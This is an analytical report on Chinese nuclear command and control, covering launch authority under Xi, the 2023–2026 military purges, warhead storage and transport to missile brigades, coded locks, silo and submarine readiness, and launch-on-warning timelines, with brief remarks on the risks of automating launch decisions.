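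Xi leads both bodies, as general secretary of the Party and as chairman of the CMC. The CMC's "chairman responsibility system" also gives him the final say there, so on the military side, joint authorization now means the agreement of Xi and one general he promoted. The other members of the Standing Committee could still restrain him, but only if he had to consult them.

Whether Xi needs anyone else's agreement to launch depends on how a launch order is validated. If the joint operations centre can send a valid order on his word alone, joint authorization is a political custom that he could ignore, but if the order needs a code that someone else holds, he cannot launch without that person. No public evidence points to a second code. Xi could probably decide alone in an emergency, though this is a judgment based on his political power, not on the documents.

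A requirement to consult would also be difficult to combine with launch on warning, because assembling several leaders, even by telephone, could take most of the minutes available. China's leaders would then have to let Xi decide alone or agree in advance on what should trigger a launch. Agreeing in advance is more worrying where machines are concerned, because a computer could carry out the instructions instead of an officer.

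### If the leaders are dead or cut off

Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have authorized lower commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack kills the leadership. The evidence does show an effort to keep the leaders alive and in contact. The Washington Times reports that China has at least two other nuclear command centres, in Shanxi and Hubei provinces, and deep bunkers called "dragon lairs". The institute inferred from these sites that China plans to keep its government and command system working during a nuclear war.

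The textbook describes similar precautions inside the missile force. Nuclear units have a basic command post, a reserve post and a rear post, and may add others. According to Cunningham, the PLA staffs the reserve and rear posts only after the alert level rises, so they would be empty if an attack came without warning. China seems to expect a period of crisis before an attack, as it did in 1969 when Lin dispersed the leaders.

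None of these measures establishes who would decide on a launch if Xi died. An officer can carry an order to an isolated unit only after someone has given it. Zhang Shengmin would be the only remaining member of the CMC, and if joint authorization is required, he would need the agreement of the surviving members of the Standing Committee. China may have a secret line of succession for the launch decision. It may also have accepted that its forces might not retaliate in the worst case, which would be consistent with its long history of putting control ahead of survivability. Chinese experts note that the problem is worse for missile submarines, because nobody can carry an order to them by hand.

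If a leader makes no arrangement for his own death, there may be nobody to order retaliation once he is killed. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to fill that gap. China's spending on bunkers suggests that its leaders would rather survive and make the decision themselves than leave it to a successor or a device. This is modest evidence, since the Soviet Union built bunkers as well as Perimeter.

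### The removals of 2023 to 2026

In peacetime nobody can observe whether officers would carry out a launch order, but Xi's treatment of the officers who would receive one gives some idea of how far he trusts them. The main removals, with the reasons that Chinese authorities gave, were these:

- **31 July 2023.** China replaced the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and its political commissar, the officer who represents the Party in the force. State media gave no reason for Li's removal, as AFP's *China replaces nuclear arsenal Rocket Force leadership* (2023) noted. Military sources told the South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief* that Li and other senior commanders were under investigation.
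- **October 2023.** China removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, who would have been responsible for approving purchases of nuclear weapons.
- **17 October 2025.** The defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including Wang Houbin, Li Yuchao's successor. The reasons were "serious violations of Party discipline" and financial crimes, according to Erickson and Sharman (2025), in *Replacement Removed*.
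- **24 January 2026.** The ministry said that Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. Jiang (2026), in *Senior military officials under investigation*, reported the official reason as suspected serious violations of discipline and law.
- **June 2026.** More generals lost their seats in the national legislature, again without a stated reason, according to CNA's *China strips generals, ex-financial regulator, politburo member of lawmaker posts* (2026).
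- **28 August 2026.** The legislature's standing committee dismissed Zhang and Liu from their state military posts, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

Xi has removed the CMC's chief of staff and two successive Rocket Force commanders, whose posts are the first links in the nuclear chain of command.

Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC alongside Xi, comes from the Rocket Force and became vice-chairman on 23 October 2025, according to AFP's *China promotes Rocket Force general after graft purge* (2025). He helps run the CMC's discipline inspection commission, which polices the armed forces. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that the purges had left the Politburo without any PLA officers until Zhang joined it on 29 October 2026.

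Xi has started to refill the ranks below. Michigan Public's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he promoted two officers to general, one of them the new head of the CMC's anti-corruption investigators. The promotions may put both in line for seats on the commission, which normally has seven members. A month later, acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many senior posts, according to observers in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that in November outsiders identified the new regional commanders from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. Outsiders who have to identify commanders this way are unlikely to know who would handle a launch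 order now.

### Corruption, disloyalty or faction

The official explanation for the dismissals is corruption, and some physical evidence supports it in the case of the Rocket Force. American intelligence blamed corruption for the faulty silo lids, and those purged included the minister responsible for nuclear purchases. A corrupt officer may still be willing to obey a launch order, but the leader worries that the missile will not work or that reports about its condition are false.

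That worry could make automation more attractive, since sensors that send data directly to Beijing are harder to corrupt than a brigade's officers. But the procurement system that supplied bad silo lids would also supply the sensors and the software. A leader who has learned that his silos might not open has good reason to doubt his contractors' other equipment, including any computer used to judge whether China is under attack.

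The evidence for disloyalty is mostly political language. After the January announcement, the *PLA Daily* published an editorial accusing Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of betraying the Party's trust and undermining the chairman responsibility system, according to StratNews Global's *Xi Removes Two Top PLA Generals*. This sounds more like a charge of defying Xi than of taking bribes. The Times of Israel's *China's top general accused of leaking nuclear weapons secrets to US* relayed a more serious accusation against Zhang, but the ministry's announcement did not mention espionage. Editorials about dismissed generals are meant to justify a decision the leadership has already made, so they are poor evidence of what the generals did, though better evidence of what Xi wants the remaining officers to fear.

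If the commanders were dismissed mainly for disloyalty, Xi would have reason to doubt that some officers would obey him, and perhaps to fear that they might act without him. This is the classic principal-agent argument for keeping warheads away from missile crews. It also makes it very unlikely that he would authorize commanders in advance to launch.

One explanation of the purge is that Xi was breaking up factions of generals who had become too powerful or who were fighting each other. The simplest version of this doesn't explain why he removed his own people. Zhang Youxia was widely seen as his closest military ally, according to GDN Online's *China investigating senior military officials Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli, says defence ministry*. Wang Houbin came from the navy to clean up the Rocket Force and lasted about two years. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military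 Organisation* (2025) argues that Xi's strategy of using the anti-corruption campaign to place loyalists in key posts has backfired. Still, an ally can build a faction of his own. If the purge was a contest among a few dozen generals, it is almost no evidence of whether a launch company would carry out an order.

Corruption probably explains most of the Rocket Force removals, and political control probably matters more in the cases of Zhang and Liu. The two motives are hard to separate because investigators can find corruption in many careers and the leadership chooses whom to investigate. Either way, Xi has shown that he does not trust senior officers merely because he appointed them. His distrust also looks lasting. Mingda Qiu, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Wu that the anti-corruption drive is no longer a campaign and is "here to stay".

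Kristensen and colleagues infer from the purges that China is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. The inference is reasonable, but China stored warheads apart from missiles long before Xi, so the purges can only be a reason to continue the practice. Base 67, which guards the warheads, is part of the Rocket Force, so when Xi removed that service's commanders, he removed the superiors of both the missile brigades and the warhead guards. Separate storage protects him against a rogue brigade, but much less against a rogue commander of the whole service, unless the guards take their orders from somebody else.

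The purges also show how much control Xi has. He dismissed the country's most senior general and two commanders of the nuclear missile force, with no public sign of resistance. He may therefore feel less need for machines to enforce his orders than a leader who expects his generals to fight back.

### What crews practise

Chinese exercises are an imperfect guide to what a missile crew would do with a real order, though textbooks and purges do not show this either. Media reports that Cunningham cites describe more realistic training, with crews living underground for long periods on rationed food and water. But some units trained to pass their evaluations and put off exercises until they had their best people or good weather, which they could not wait for in a war.

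Some of the training is hard to reconcile with the textbook's chain of command. Kristensen and colleagues describe drills in which soldiers learn each other's jobs, so that the driver of a missile launcher also knows how to fire the missile and a measurement specialist knows how to command. This helps a unit keep operating after casualties, but it also means more people could launch if they had a complete weapon.

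In an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion heard that an enemy missile would kill its soldiers in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. The published account does not specify whether the unit was nuclear or conventional, or whether the exercise assumed that a launch order had already arrived. If the battalion was nuclear and had no order, its commander broke the rule the CMC set in 1967. More likely, the missiles were conventional, or he already had permission to fire and was choosing only the moment. Even so, the PLA was training an officer several levels below Beijing to fire quickly on his own judgment. The main physical safeguard against a nuclear battalion's commander doing the same is that his battalion does not hold warheads.

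## Where the warheads are kept and how they reach the missiles

China keeps most of its nuclear warheads in a central store in the Qinling Mountains of Shaanxi province, in central China. Before a warhead can be launched, soldiers have to take it out of the store, move it to the right region, pass it to a missile brigade and fit it to a missile. Outsiders know this route mainly from two studies. *China's Nuclear Warhead Storage and Handling System* (Stokes, 2010) identified the store and the organization that runs it. *Dancers at the Knife's Edge* (Matthew Bruzzese, China Aerospace Studies Institute, March 2026) traced the warheads further towards the launchers.

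### How outsiders traced the warheads

In public, the PLA usually refers to its units by five-digit numbers instead of their real names. A number may appear in a state newspaper's story about a model soldier, or under the title of a technical paper. If it repeatedly appears with the same town and the same kind of work, an analyst can make a good guess at what the unit does.

Stokes had been a US defence attaché in Beijing in the early 1990s. Minnick (2010) reports in *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd* that Stokes found the store while reading Chinese-language publications from the PLA and other state institutions. He also used Google Earth images. A satellite can photograph a tunnel's entrance but not its contents, so the claim that a particular tunnel holds warheads depends on the publications.

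Stokes called his result an "initial mosaic" and thought he could assemble it because Chinese censorship was relaxing. Bruzzese, however, had to work from scattered scraps after a crackdown on open sources intensified over the two years before he published. PLA writers also rarely use the word "warhead". They prefer "special equipment" or "national treasure", which can also mean other things, so a story about soldiers guarding a national treasure may not be about a nuclear weapon.

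Unit names are also easy to confuse. The warhead organization, now called Base 67, was called Base 22 in 2010. At that time, "Base 067" was a rocket-engine complex a few hundred miles away that belonged to a state aerospace company.

The two studies are not fully independent, since Bruzzese acknowledges building on Stokes's work. Kristensen and colleagues also cite Bruzzese. But other sources support the claim that warheads are stored separately. The Pentagon, which has its own intelligence, reported in 2024 that part of the force keeps launchers, missiles and warheads apart in peacetime. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also told Minnick in 2010 that Chinese nuclear missiles "are not nuclear in peacetime".

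There is less evidence about the warheads the closer they get to the launchers. Bruzzese found a good deal about the central warhead store, much less about the regional bases and brigades, and almost nothing about the new missile silos.

### Who has custody

The organization that is now Base 67 dates from 1958, six years before China's first nuclear test, and at first it answered directly to the CMC. It moved to Shaanxi in 1969, the year China and the Soviet Union fought on their border, and came under the Second Artillery in 1980.

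Before 1980, a missile commander had to get warheads from people outside his own service, and the two chains of command met only at the CMC. Since then, the people who store the warheads and the people who fire the missiles have had the same commander. The earlier arrangement was the stronger safeguard, and China gave it up four years before the missile force became able to launch on its own. The two steps may be connected, because one headquarters can bring warheads and missiles together more easily than two, but this is a guess based on the dates. If it is right, the change is an exception to Chinese leaders' usual choice of control over readiness.

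Stokes told Minnick that some American specialists had assumed Chinese civilians controlled the stockpile, perhaps because civilians were the people they met at conferences. The summary of Stokes's study, which the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes in *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), describes a peacetime system that the Second Artillery manages but keeps "separate and distinct" from the missile bases and their launch brigades. Lewis found the overall account unsurprising but the detail "jaw-dropping".

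The service that fires the missiles therefore also has custody of the warheads, although its missile brigades do not. India separates the two further by using civilian agencies, so no general there commands both warheads and missiles.

The Chinese arrangement still restrains officers below the top of the Rocket Force. Cunningham notes that the central depot has the same rank as a missile base, a large command with its own headquarters and several brigades. A base commander therefore cannot simply order the depot to hand over warheads, because the depot's commander is his equal in rank.

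It is less clear what would stop the Rocket Force's own commander from removing warheads without authorization. According to Cunningham, warheads may leave storage only after the CMC and the Politburo order a higher alert level, but no public source explains how the guards verify such an order. If it reaches them only through Rocket Force headquarters, a commander there could fake one. If they check with the CMC themselves, they still provide some of the protection that China had before 1980.

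Stokes also found that the Second Artillery seemed to control warheads meant for the air force and navy. If that is still true, the navy cannot arm a missile submarine without another service's help. Cunningham could not determine the navy's role in handling its own warheads.

### From the central store to a launcher

The Rocket Force has nine numbered bases. Kristensen and colleagues list six that operate missiles, each with six to eight brigades. They list Base 67 as responsible for the warheads and another base as responsible for infrastructure, and they assume the ninth handles training and tests.

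Base 67 has units that store, regularly test, guard and transport the warheads, and others that would respond to a nuclear accident. An undated guide for American commanders from the China Aerospace Studies Institute says most warheads stay there for the long term. A small number are with the six missile bases at any time. The guide probably describes the force before most of its recent expansion, because it lists only one brigade with the DF-41, a mobile long-range missile, while American officials counted at least two by 2021.

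Warheads travel between the central store and the missile bases by rail, road and air. Stokes told Minnick that they move back and forth as part of China's deterrence strategy. The transport units therefore get regular practice, and outsiders cannot be sure how many warheads are in the central store on a given day.

At the regional level, an "equipment inspection" regiment takes over the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues, drawing on Bruzzese, say these regiments are responsible for storing, managing and transporting all the warheads assigned to the brigades in their area. They coordinate the handover with the missile base's logistics regiment, which may carry the warheads itself. The warheads then go to a brigade, where a technical battalion prepares missiles for the launch battalions.

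The table follows a warhead that starts in the central store and goes to a missile brigade.

| Who acts | What they do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CMC | Orders a higher alert level, which allows warheads to leave the store | Good |
| Base 67 | Takes the warhead out, checks it and sends it to a missile base | Good on the role, thin on the procedure |
| Inspection regiment | Receives, stores and tests it in the region | Fairly good |
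| Logistics regiment | May carry it to the brigade | Weak |
| Technical battalion | Prepares the missile and perhaps fits the warhead | Weak |
| Launch battalion | Fires, after a separate order from the CMC | Good |

By this count, six organizations must act before the missile can fire, or five if the warhead is already in a regional store. Rocket Force headquarters and missile base headquarters would normally also pass on the orders, but they never handle the weapon, and the command network can bypass the missile base.

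The six organizations are not six independent checks, because all of them except the CMC belong to the Rocket Force, and they share more superiors as a warhead moves toward the missile. While the warhead is in the central store, the people guarding it and the people who would fire it have no common superior below Rocket Force headquarters. In a regional store, they seem to share a base commander, unless Base 67 keeps some authority over the regional stores. Once the warhead reaches a brigade, one commander is in charge of both the technical battalion and the launch battalions. The separation is therefore strongest in peacetime and weakest just before a launch, when a mistaken or disloyal commander could do the most harm.

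### Why the route needs people

Software could issue an order at any of these stages, but several groups of people would still have to unload the railway wagons and attach the warheads to the missiles, however much of the warning and planning a computer had done.

If a faulty warning system generated an order to release warheads when there was no crisis, the soldiers at the storage site would probably find it odd and might ask about it. Even if they obeyed at once, loading and transporting the warheads would take time, during which the leadership could discover the error and recall them.

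The soldiers would be a weak check on the decision itself, though, because their job is to check that an order is genuine and they can't judge whether it is wise. If a computer sent an order with the right codes, it would look exactly like one from Xi, and trained soldiers would probably carry it out. Separate storage helps mainly by adding a delay, during which someone with authority can step in.

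That benefit also disappears in a serious crisis. Once the CMC has ordered the warheads out of storage and crews have fitted them to the missiles, they can be launched quickly, and a machine could in principle send the final order. Separate storage protects well against a false alarm in peacetime, like the one Petrov dealt with in 1983, but it would do little about one that came weeks into a war over Taiwan.

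Specialists have given different reasons for central storage. Hans Kristensen told Minnick in 2010 that it reflected the CMC's wish to keep control of the weapons. Stokes mentioned the weapons' political significance and the possible consequences of an accident or unauthorized use. Li Bin contrasted China with the United States and Russia, whose missiles are on hair-trigger alert and could go off by accident.

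If China's leaders mostly wanted control over their officers, they would have no particular reason to fear automation. But if they worried about accidental launch, as Li suggested, they should also worry about software errors, since a false alarm could lead to an accidental launch. Li was a scholar talking to a reporter, so his remark is only slight evidence of what the leaders thought, but it is more relevant to automation than the usual explanation about loyalty.

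### Mating, brigade stores and the silos

Nobody outside China knows at what point in a crisis the PLA would mate its warheads to their missiles. After the CMC raised the alert level, the PLA could move some warheads early and keep them near the missiles for days, while others might never leave the central store.

It is also uncertain where warheads are mated to missiles. Kristensen and colleagues, citing Bruzzese, think brigade personnel probably do this on site at the three new silo fields, while other brigades have it done at the level of the missile base. Bruzzese was more tentative. If specialists from the missile base do the mating, a mobile brigade's crews cannot produce a complete weapon by themselves, whereas a brigade that does its own mating could produce one as soon as the warhead arrived.

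The number of warheads near the missiles in peacetime is just as unclear. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's guide says that brigades do not regularly keep warheads on site. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, and think China's "moderate" peacetime alert might mean that a few designated units have warheads installed, or that the CMC controls warheads in stores close enough to release quickly. They also think a small number of missiles might carry live warheads during training exercises. Any of these would be consistent with the statement that China stores nearly all its warheads separately, because "nearly all" of 620 could still exclude a few dozen.

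The silos are the largest gap in what is known about where the warheads are. China has built 320 silos in three fields, and the Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them hold missiles, which may or may not have warheads on them. Kristensen and colleagues have seen underground installations that could store warheads at two of the fields, but a rail transfer point at only one.

Crews can drive a mobile missile to its warhead, but warheads for silo-based missiles must be delivered to the silos. If, for illustration, one team could deliver and fit warheads at two silos a day, it would need 50 days to arm 100 silos, and ten teams would need five days. To arm the silos in time, China could build large local stores and train many teams, or it could count on a long period of tension before any attack. The simplest solution would be to leave the warheads on the missiles, in which case most of the organizations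 in the table would have finished their work months or years before a launch.

### The missile that can change warheads

The DF-26, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, seems to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role. Its crews can probably swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one in the field, which would mean delivering and fitting the nuclear warhead close to the fighting.

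In *China's DF-26*, Pollack and LaFoy cite a 2017 feature by the state broadcaster CCTV, found by P. W. Singer and Ma Xiu, about a brigade that Singer and Ma identified as the 646 Brigade. It showed an exercise in which launch units fired conventional missiles, moved, reloaded and prepared for a nuclear counterstrike. Pollack and LaFoy also cite writers from the Academy of Military Science, who in 2015 described the DF-26 in a Chinese newspaper with the slogan "change the warhead, not the missile" and praised its fast switch between nuclear and conventional use.

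The launch vehicle supports this reading. At a parade in September 2015, the cover over the missile's nose looked like the one on the DF-21, which splits and falls away before launch. Later pictures show a different cover, with its top half hinged to the truck, so a crew can open and close it repeatedly to reach the warhead. According to The Washington Times, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reached a similar conclusion in 2024, calling the swappable warhead "unique among China's nuclear capable systems". CSIS, a Washington think tank, also says that crews can swap the payloads rapidly in the field.

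In 2016 Jordan Wilson, a researcher for a US congressional commission, thought the modular design probably meant that China could assign the same launch vehicle to either a nuclear or a conventional brigade, not that one brigade would switch between the two roles. The CCTV feature is strong evidence against this for the 646 Brigade, but Pollack and LaFoy thought it was not enough to settle the question for every DF-26 brigade. They also could not tell whether crews change the warhead while the missile is on the launch vehicle or lift the missile off first, though they considered the second method more practical.

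The motive, according to the newspaper article, is that China has only a limited number of nuclear weapons, and a last-minute change of warhead would let the DF-26 join the nuclear force when needed. According to The Washington Times (2010), Stokes saw that China was deploying long-range missiles faster than it was building warheads, and inferred that it might want some of the missiles for conventional strikes. The imbalance persists. Kristensen and colleagues count about 775 launchers for land-based missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, more than the 620 warheads in the whole stockpile. They assign only about 100 warheads to regional missiles such as the DF-26.

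A brigade that can swap warheads may not have any nuclear ones in peacetime. Its crews can practise with dummies, and the CMC would still have to order the real warheads out of storage. But in a war that started with conventional weapons, the brigade would already be in the field firing missiles when the nuclear warheads arrived. If the swap works as the newspaper article suggests, separate trucks would probably bring them to the launch units. The warheads' custodians and the missile crews would then work side by side, perhaps for days, before anyone decided whether to use them.

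An enemy could not tell which launchers had nuclear warheads nearby. Pollack and LaFoy compare attacking the launchers to Russian roulette. They recount a meeting in Beijing where an American asked what China would do if conventional strikes hit its nuclear forces. A retired senior Chinese military official reportedly answered, "Try it and see."

### Coded locks

Once a warhead is on a missile, the only physical barrier left may be a coded lock called a permissive action link. Unlike a guarded tunnel, the lock travels with the warhead, so it can protect the weapon on a train, in a regional store or on a launcher in the field.

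The evidence that China has such locks is indirect. Cunningham infers that it does from Chinese scientists' request for American help in the 1990s, which the *Washington Post* reported in 2001. The request shows that the weapon designers were interested and suggests that they did not yet have locks they were satisfied with, but it does not show that the PLA later installed any. The inference is still reasonable, since a country that can put several warheads on one missile should be able to build a coded lock. But the locks might be only on newer warheads, and nobody outside China seems to know who holds the codes.

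Even less is known about when someone would enter the code, although the lock's value depends on it. If specialists unlocked each warhead before handing it to the brigade, the launch crew would have a usable weapon from then on, and the lock would have protected the warhead only on the journey. If the code came with the final launch order, the crew could not fire until the leadership decided to launch. Once a missile has its warhead, only the second arrangement would fit Narang's account of late delegation.

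A computer can store and transmit the code for a lock, but it cannot take a warhead out of separate storage in a tunnel and drive it to a launcher. If China keeps more of its missiles armed and relies on locks to control them, the last safeguard will depend on who holds the codes and whether a person has to release them.

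## Missiles held ready: silos, submarines and launch on warning

Launch on warning is hard to combine with storing warheads apart from missiles, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. If China means to fire before an attack lands, some of its missiles must already be fitted with warheads, either permanently or from early in a crisis.

China is building most of the other things it would need to launch on warning, including silos, warning satellites and radars. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), it is doing so mainly because it fears that its forces would not survive an attack. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they worried that American strikes and missile defences could leave them unable to retaliate. They settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16.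 On this reading, launching quickly is one way to preserve the ability to retaliate. Another is to hide missiles in tunnels or at sea, where they do not have to be launched quickly.

### What the Pentagon reports

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), published that December, puts China's stockpile "in the low 600s through 2024". It describes production as slower than in previous years but says China "remains on track to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compares the slowdown with an estimated increase of 100 warheads a year since 2020. Starting from about 610 at the end of 2024, China could still reach 1,000 by the end of 2030 by adding about 65 a year, which is below that earlier rate. But the Pentagon's previous report had already estimated more than 600, so production would have to pick up again.

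The report says China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards early warning counterstrike, which it calls similar to launch on warning. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, reached much the same view at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, judging that China is "likely adopting" this posture. The Pentagon is less sure of some parts of the picture than of others:

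| Pentagon's claim | Its confidence | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 silos in the three new fields hold DF-31-class missiles | "likely" | Commercial satellite images show no widespread loading |
| Those missiles are meant for early warning counterstrike | "very likely" | They could also wait for an attack to land |
| China launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025 | "probably" | China has described earlier satellites in the series as civilian, according to Cheng |
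| The satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch | "reportedly" | No public test results |
| Ground radars can confirm what the satellites detect | "probably" | Researchers have located at least five radar sites |

The nuclear section of the Pentagon's 2025 report does not say whether the missiles in the silos have warheads on them, which is the most important point for custody. It also leaves out the Pentagon's 2024 statement that part of the force keeps launchers, missiles and warheads apart. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the new format focuses on new information and no longer repeats older assessments, so the omission is not a retraction.

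The 2024 report also described the other part of the force, which the Pentagon believed was on heightened readiness. Missile brigades practise "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", in which one battalion stands ready to launch quickly. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that these drills do not require live warheads.

Missile launches in 2024 add a little to the evidence that China is preparing to launch on warning. In September the Rocket Force fired an unarmed DF-31B about 11,000 kilometres from Hainan island into the Pacific. According to Cheng, the analyst Decker Eveleth thinks the launch may have been meant to simulate an early warning counterstrike and show China's leaders that the force was reliable. The Pentagon offers a simpler explanation, that China was rehearsing a show of force and checking the missile at full range. In December the PLA launched several intercontinental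 missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The December launches are better evidence, because a country planning to fire before its silos are hit must be able to launch many missiles at once. But the same skill would help China fire its surviving missiles after an attack.

China has also changed who runs its warning system. Until 2024 the radars belonged to the Strategic Support Force, a branch of the PLA that handled space and information warfare. China then dissolved that force, and the Aerospace Force, which took over its space work, answers directly to the CMC. Cheng thinks this probably gives the CMC closer oversight of early warning. The change could also shorten the route from a sensor to the people who decide on a launch.

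### Are there warheads in the silos?

Kristensen and colleagues also estimate the stockpile at about 620, but cannot reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the forces they can see. They start with the known launchers, estimate how many have a nuclear role, and assign each missile a number of warheads. To get above 600, they have to assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They conclude that China must have produced many warheads for missiles it is still putting into service. The two estimates are therefore less independent than their similar totals make them appear.

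They also searched images from several commercial satellite companies and did not find widespread loading at any of the three silo fields. In 2024, the covers used during what appeared to be lid repairs at the Yumen field in Gansu province were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. Commercial satellites could have missed the loading, so this evidence does not refute the Pentagon. The Pentagon is probably the better source on how many missiles are in place because it has its own satellites and other intelligence.

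The Pentagon's own figures put a rough limit on how many of the new silos could be loaded. It counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles. The new fields hold 320 of the launchers, which leaves 230 elsewhere. If all 230 are loaded, 170 missiles remain for the new silos, or fewer if China keeps any as spares.

A missile can sit in a silo while its warhead is stored nearby. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purges make it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. The U.S. Department of Defense says the purges may have made China's leaders doubt the force's readiness, but it thinks China loaded missiles into the silos anyway. Both judgments could be right if the missiles are in place without warheads.

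The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 24 Chinese warheads were already on missiles in 2024. This is the strongest published claim of its kind, and Cheng cites it as evidence of change. But Kristensen and Korda wrote the estimate, so it does not independently confirm their other work. In 2026 they and their colleagues treated warheads on missiles as only a possibility.

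### Critics who think the estimates are too low

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks the Federation of American Scientists and the Pentagon both badly underestimate China's nuclear arsenal. The Federation counted about 30 loaded silos in early 2025, and by December the Pentagon counted more than 100. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) argues that this increase alone implies at least 70 more warheads, which makes a slowdown in China's buildup unlikely. He thinks the true number of loaded silos is closer to 150. He also suggests that each missile may carry several warheads, and cites the analyst Richard Fisher's projection that China will have between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads by 2035.

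Schneider's figure of 150 loaded silos is plausible, since it is below the rough ceiling of 170. His argument about the slowdown is weaker. He makes an exception, "Unless the Chinese are deploying ICBMs without warheads", but China has done that with most of its missiles for decades. China could also be filling silos now with missiles whose warheads it made earlier, as Kristensen and colleagues suppose, in which case the number of loaded silos could rise quickly while warhead production slowed.

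An American commander testified in 2023 that a version of the DF-31 missile could carry more than one warhead. This is possible but unproven. Kristensen and colleagues still count one warhead per missile, because carrying several would require a smaller warhead and the extra weight would shorten the missile's range.

Fisher's projection is much harder to believe. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China's stocks of weapons material could support about 1,000 warheads by around 2030, and a much larger force would need new production. Two reactors that could supply plutonium are behind schedule. By some estimates they could eventually yield 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 80 warheads at an assumed 4 kilograms each. That would add only several hundred warheads by 2035. Zhang thinks material is a weaker constraint than people often assume, but China could have more than 6,000 warheads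 by then only if it were almost no constraint.

American forecasts of China's warhead stockpile have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. The Pentagon then expected the stockpile to double in a decade, but it roughly tripled in four years. Schneider's suspicion of official estimates is therefore reasonable, though he offers no direct evidence for his suggestion that Chinese disinformation may have produced the latest one.

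Control of the weapons depends more on where the warheads are kept than on how many there are. Putting a hundred warheads on missiles in silos would change the old system, even though storing a thousand in guarded tunnels would not. A larger force could even reduce the pressure to fire quickly, because more of it would survive a first strike. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that this might make China's leaders less likely to overreact.

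### Warheads at sea

A missile submarine on a deterrent patrol must carry its warheads. China has six missile submarines, each with 12 missiles. The Pentagon has said since 2022 that they conduct "near-continuous" patrols, which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that at least one boat is at sea intermittently. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four at their base on Hainan and the other two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol. This suggests that China does not rely on always having a submarine at sea.

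Whether the submarines carry warheads is still unconfirmed. If they do, the CMC has given the navy custody of warheads in peacetime, which it has long been reluctant to give to any service. The number would be small. With one warhead per missile, a single submarine would carry 12, or about 2% of the stockpile.

Sea water blocks most radio signals. A submerged submarine can receive very low frequency signals near the surface, but these carry little information and the boat cannot reply the same way. To use faster links, it must raise an antenna, which makes it easier to find. An order may therefore arrive late, and the crew may not be able to ask Beijing about a message they doubt. China's leaders have to choose between giving the crew everything needed to launch, as Britain does, and accepting that a submarine will never fire if it loses contact.

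Outsiders do not know which they have chosen. Kristensen and colleagues presume that China is working on reliable communications and on ways to stop a crew from launching without authorization, but describe no particular device. In July 2025 state television broadcast film of a patrol in which a sailor promised that his unit would fire "without hesitation" when ordered. The remark supports the rule that crews wait for an order, but does not show whether they could physically fire without one. As on land, that depends on whether the warheads have coded locks and who holds the codes.

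China's older technology may help its leaders keep control. Its submarines are noisy, so in a war the navy would probably keep them in protected waters close to home, in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea near Beijing. Communication should be easier there than in the open Pacific, and escorts could protect the boats. However, even the newer JL-3 missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and from the Bohai Sea it can reach only the north-west. Quieter submarines could operate farther from China, but their crews would then be harder to contact.

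On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched what was probably an older JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. It was China's third missile test in that ocean, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The test showed that the missile works at full range. It was much weaker evidence that a launch order would reach a submarine in a war, when an enemy might be jamming the signal or hunting the boat.

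Submarines give China a reason to loosen custody of some warheads, but they also reduce the need for a quick decision to launch. With missiles that survive at sea, the leadership can wait until it knows whether an attack was real, even if that takes days. Silos allow tighter custody because China can guard them on its own territory, but they increase the pressure to launch quickly because an enemy can find them on satellite images and target every one.

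### How many minutes remain

The Pentagon's figures for China's satellites allow an estimate of how long a leader would have to decide whether to launch. The table assumes that American land-based missiles take 30 minutes to reach the silos, that Chinese missiles already carry their warheads, and that the alert reaches a command centre four minutes after launch, the upper end of the Pentagon's range of three to four minutes. The other times are illustrative.

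| Minutes after launch | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enemy missiles leave their silos | Starting point |
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the launch | Pentagon |
| 4 | A Chinese command centre receives the alert | Pentagon's slower figure |
| 7 | Duty officers finish their first check | Assumes 3 minutes |
| 10 | Xi is on the line and has heard the report | Assumes 3 minutes |
| 20 | Radar detects the incoming warheads | Assumes detection 4,000 km away, at 7 km a second |
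| 24 | Last moment to give the order | Assumes 6 minutes to send it, check it and launch |
| 30 | The warheads land | Assumed flight time |

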